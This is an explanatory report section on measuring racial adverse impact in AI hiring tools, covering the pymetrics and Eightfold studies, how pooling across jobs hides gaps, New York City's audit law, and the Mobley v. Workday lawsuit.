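
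## Real applicants: selection rates in deployed tools, and the law

To find out how an employer's own software treats applicants, researchers need records of real applications from the employer or its software vendor. They compare the selection rates of Black and White applicants in these records and calculate the impact ratio from them. A low ratio shows that one group was selected less often, but it can't explain why, because nobody assigned the names at random as in an experiment, and the groups may differ in schooling, experience and the jobs they apply for.

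Unlike name-swap tests, audits of real records can include Black applicants whose names don't suggest their race, because many applicants state their race themselves.

### Four million applications through one vendor

The largest study of this kind is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It covers 4,197,168 applications made between December 2018 and December 2022, using records from the vendor pymetrics. About 3.4 million people applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

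The pymetrics tools assessed applicants through 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Because the tools were not language models and did not read resumes, the results can't be used to estimate how often language models disadvantage Black applicants, but they do show what an audit of a deployed tool can miss.

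Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the applications and found no gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data. They then tested each position separately, because the federal guidelines apply the rule job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was also statistically significant, meaning that z was at least 1.96:

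z = (higher rate − lower rate) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction because they ran so many tests. The pooled ratios below are calculated from the pooled rates.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
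|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the result for Black applicants. Comparing each group with whichever group did best in that position makes the test more likely to find a gap, but this applies equally to Hispanic applicants, who were about as numerous as Black applicants, and the test flagged only 6 positions for them. It flagged 82 positions for Black applicants, and would have flagged 136 without the correction for multiple tests.

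The 25.87% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, and many of those applications succeeded. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed, or 7.45% of all their applications. Within these positions, the gap averages about 29 percentage points. The share of applications is higher than the share of positions partly because a gap is easier to detect in a position with many applicants.

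The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, describes the 26% as a share of applicants, but 30.70% of Black applicants applied for at least one flagged position. The summary also says the tools "increase racial bias", but the study can't show an increase because it has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without the tools.

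About 60% of applicants didn't state their race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect their totals to be too low, which is reasonable for the number of people affected. But the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differ from those who didn't. The study also applies a US rule to applicants worldwide. Only about 35% of the applicants whose country was recorded lived in the United States, so US law may not cover some of the flagged positions.

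The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability either, so they can't say whether the people pymetrics turned down would have done the job well, or whether another tool would have served the employers equally well with a smaller gap. The company says it tries to remove bias from every model it builds, and that outside researchers had confirmed this for seven models in a study that pymetrics funded. But a model that treats groups equally in a training sample can still produce a gap among actual applicants.

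When employers use the same vendor, their decisions are linked, even if they look separate to the applicant. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one employer used, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If the decisions were independent, the average rejection rate of about 42% would produce a figure of roughly 3%. The study's more prominent figure, that 4% of those who applied for ten positions were rejected every time, covers only about 20 people.

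### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose that a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job.

| Job | Black applicants | Black applicants recommended | White applicants | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 800 | 560 (70%) | 200 | 140 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 200 | 60 (30%) | 800 | 400 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 1,000 | 540 (54%) | 0.87 |

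The finance job has clear adverse impact, with a ratio of 0.60 and a z of 5.1. When the jobs are pooled, White applicants are the disadvantaged group, and the ratio passes the four-fifths rule. The finance job's gap disappears in the pooled figures because most Black applicants applied for the job that accepts a larger share of its applicants.

Pooling can hide the gap in the finance job even when both groups apply to the two jobs in the same proportions. If each group had sent half its applications to each job, the pooled rates would be 50% and 60%, a ratio of 0.83, which also passes, because the warehouse job's equal selection rates shrink the overall gap.

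Stanford HAI gives a third explanation, in which a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so the opposite patterns cancel out. This is probably not the main reason in the pymetrics data, where only 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact against White applicants. Dilution and differences in where people applied are more likely. Even grouping positions by broad occupation hid the adverse impact, except in architecture and engineering, where the ratio for Black applicants was 0.65, based on eight positions.

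Pooling can also create a gap that exists in no job. If both jobs treated the groups identically but 80% of Black applicants chose the finance job, at 30%, and 80% of White applicants chose the warehouse job, at 70%, the pooled rates would be 38% and 62%. An employer with that record would fail the four-fifths rule without having a single job that did. (In the top-share tests of embedding models, pooling produced more failures for another reason, which is that those tests measure significance and pooling enlarges the sample.)

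Testing each position also has a drawback, because most jobs at a small employer attract too few applicants for a test to detect even a large gap. In the finance example, z would fall to 1.6 with a tenth as many applicants, and the job would not count as having adverse impact.

### Language models and a production model on the same applicants

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares nine language models with Match Score, a model that the hiring-software company Eightfold trained on past hiring decisions. All four authors work for Eightfold, so they were testing their employer's product against possible substitutes.

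The study used about 10,000 real applicant-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. Applicants had stated their race or gender, and the records showed whether each one had succeeded, for example by getting an on-site interview or an offer. Software removed names, addresses and other personal details from the resumes before any model processed them. The language models were also instructed not to judge applicants by race or other protected characteristics.

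Anzenberg and colleagues counted an applicant as selected if their score was at or above the model's median. For each model, they reported the lowest impact ratio of any racial group. That ratio was 0.957 for Match Score. Among the language models, it ranged from 0.640 for o3-mini to 0.809 for DeepSeek R1, the only one above 0.8. The paper gives every group's ratio for three of the models.

| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
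|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.957 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Black | 0.988 | 0.860 | 0.810 |
| Hispanic | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.705 |
| Native American | 0.996 | 0.774 | 0.698 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.996 | 0.841 | 0.787 |
| Two or more races | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.821 |
| White | 0.989 | 0.895 | 0.859 |

The low headline ratios mostly reflect a gap between Asian applicants, whom both language models selected most often, and Native American applicants, whom they selected least. Selection rates for Black and White applicants were much closer. GPT-4o selected 65.9% of Black applicants and 68.5% of White ones, a ratio of 0.96, so its headline ratio of 0.774 greatly overstates bias against Black applicants. The Black-White ratio was 0.94 for Llama 4 Maverick and practically 1 for Match Score.

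Taking the lowest of seven ratios also exaggerates gaps, since one small group can have a low rate by chance. The margin of error on GPT-4o's figure is 0.071, so its true ratio could be above 0.8. Anzenberg and colleagues nonetheless attribute the differences to "inherent bias" and not to noise, which their data can't support because they don't report how often each group succeeded. If Asian applicants in this sample had more relevant experience, an accurate and unbiased model would select more of them.

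Match Score was also more accurate, ranking a successful applicant above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. But the records come from Eightfold's own audit data, and the paper doesn't report whether recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they decided whom to interview. If they did, the ratings helped to determine the outcomes used to measure the product's accuracy. A test run by someone outside the company, on applicants whom Eightfold's software had never rated, would be more convincing.

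### Why a name-swap audit and an impact ratio can disagree

A name-swap audit of the language models as Eightfold used them would find no gap, because the software deleted the names. Yet most of the models had impact ratios below 0.8. A name swap measures only the effect of the name, so it misses the other differences between groups that an impact ratio reflects.

The methods can disagree in either direction, as two hypothetical tools show. An auditor runs the real applications through each tool, then resubmits the Black applicants' resumes under White-associated names.

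| Tool | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black applicants selected under White names | Gap due to names | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 50% | 38% | 40% | 2 points | 0.76 |
| Tool B | 50% | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 1.00 |

Tool A fails the four-fifths rule, but names account for only 2 points of the 12-point gap between the groups, and deleting them would raise the ratio only to 0.80. The other 10 points could come from real differences in qualifications, or from details such as a college or a postcode that stand in for race. Tool B selects both groups at the same rate, but its response to names is more biased than Tool A's. Its Black applicants have stronger resumes, and the penalty for their names cancels that advantage.

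An employer with Tool B could pass every audit of selection rates and still be turning people away because of their names. An auditor who swapped names on resumes given to Tool A would find about the same gap as the best-known experiments on human employers, but would miss most of the disparity. To explain the other 10 points, the auditor would have to know which qualifications matter for the job and compare Black and White applicants who have them.

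The two methods can also give different results because they use different applicants. The gap in a name-swap audit depends on how many of the researchers' resumes are borderline, whereas an impact ratio depends on who applied. A recruiting campaign that drew applications from many Black graduates without the required experience could lower the impact ratio even though the tool had not changed.

### When a recruiter makes the final choice

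The impact ratio for a tool's recommendations can differ from the ratio for interviews. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. If recruiters interview everyone it recommends and nobody else, the ratio for interviews is also 0.70. If they instead interview 75% of the people it recommends and 25% of the rest, the interview rates are 50% and 42.5%. The ratio for interviews is then 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the ratio for recommendations fails it.

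A tool's effect on applicants also depends on how closely recruiters follow it. In the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, participants showed little racial preference without AI recommendations. When the AI recommended only candidates of one race for high-status jobs, participants largely followed it, so nearly all of the disparity came from the AI. But that is an extreme bias, and real tools with selection-rate ratios of 0.7 to 0.9 would give recruiters more mixed recommendations.

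Evidence from recruiters is less uniform. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which experienced recruiters who doubted AI still tended to accept its advice, even when it was inconsistent. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which people shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time. They also cite conflicting findings on whether recommendations make human decisions fairer. Some studies found that recommendations bring in less conventional candidates, while another found that they make the outcome more discriminatory.

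How close the tool's own ratio is to the ratio for interviews probably depends most on the number of applications. The average pymetrics position attracted 2,404, and no recruiter is likely to read the thousand or so that the model didn't recommend. The two ratios should be close for such jobs, at least as far as the tool's rejections are concerned, but could be quite different for a job with 30 applicants.

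### Adverse impact under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on job discrimination, covers adverse impact as well as intentional discrimination. Lawyers call a claim based on adverse impact a disparate impact claim. Bommasani and colleagues explain that a low impact ratio can justify an investigation and serve as evidence in court, but the employer's conduct may still be legal. That depends largely on whether the selection procedure serves a real business need and whether a less discriminatory one would meet the same need.

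Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. Executive Order 14281 made these cases a low priority in April 2025, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Before that, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had supported the applicants suing Workday and cited its own guidance on measuring the adverse impact of AI. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The commission has also sent the White House, for review, its plan to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

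In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports that larger employers have had to file since 1966 on the race and sex of their workforce. The EEOC has used these reports to set priorities and to inform some investigations (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The reports count employees, not applicants, so they never gave a selection rate. But they could show that a company employed very few Black workers in a particular kind of job, which might be a reason to ask for its applicant records.

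None of these steps changes Title VII. Applicants can still sue, but they now have less government help getting the data.

### New York City's prescribed ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual in prescribing the calculation. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use automated tools to screen applicants have needed an independent bias audit every year and have had to notify candidates. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor does the same with scoring rates in place of selection rates:

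scoring rate = (people in the group who score above the median) ÷ (all people in the group)

The law sets no minimum ratio for a tool. Employers publish the results, and readers can compare them with 0.8.

An auditor can use the median as a cut-off without knowing how each employer uses the scores. But the median can hide a disparity among the top scorers, from whom many employers choose. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups each follow a bell curve, and the averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the rates are about 6% and 4%, a ratio of 0.66, but the official audit would still report 0.85.

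Vendors can also combine data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues read the city's worked example as an instruction to auditors to merge all of it, across jobs and even across employers. This kind of pooling made the pymetrics models appear to pass. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require a ratio for each position.

Enforcement has also been weak. Mills reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", partly because officials had misrouted complaints and only superficially reviewed employers' posted audits. The city agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Bommasani and colleagues add that employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them, so the published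 audits are probably not a representative sample of the tools in use.

### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of whether applicants can hold a software vendor responsible for adverse impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used Workday's software. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, that some rejections came within hours, and that his resume lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

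The court dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims proceed. It also held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the rejecting and advancing of candidates to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly rejected Workday's latest attempt to narrow the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that claims under California's anti-discrimination law can continue even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not had permission to add it. Mobley's Title VII claim,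 which concerns Black applicants, remains.

The ruling decided which claims can go forward, not whether the tools disadvantage anyone. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent whole classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

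The dispute is partly about whether results from different jobs can be pooled. Workday argues that a court would have to examine its role job by job, because customers choose which of three features to use and how to configure them. Lin took a different view when she provisionally allowed the group age claim in May 2025. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* quotes her as saying that differences between units don't defeat a case if statistics can prove the "net disparate impact" of a single policy.

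A net figure lets one case cover many people, but it could also weaken that case. In the pymetrics data, the net ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, although dozens of positions failed it. With millions of applications, even a ratio of 0.99 could be statistically significant, so the court may have to decide how large a net gap must be to support the case.

Workday also notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, so about 92% of applications ended without one. Most people would therefore report rejections from both kinds of employer even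 if the features were strongly biased. A useful test would compare the selection rates of Black and White applicants at each kind of employer.

The published accounts of the case contain no such rates. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but on May 29, 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that it could withhold the results from the plaintiffs because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that the judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which Workday has no legal right to demand from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.
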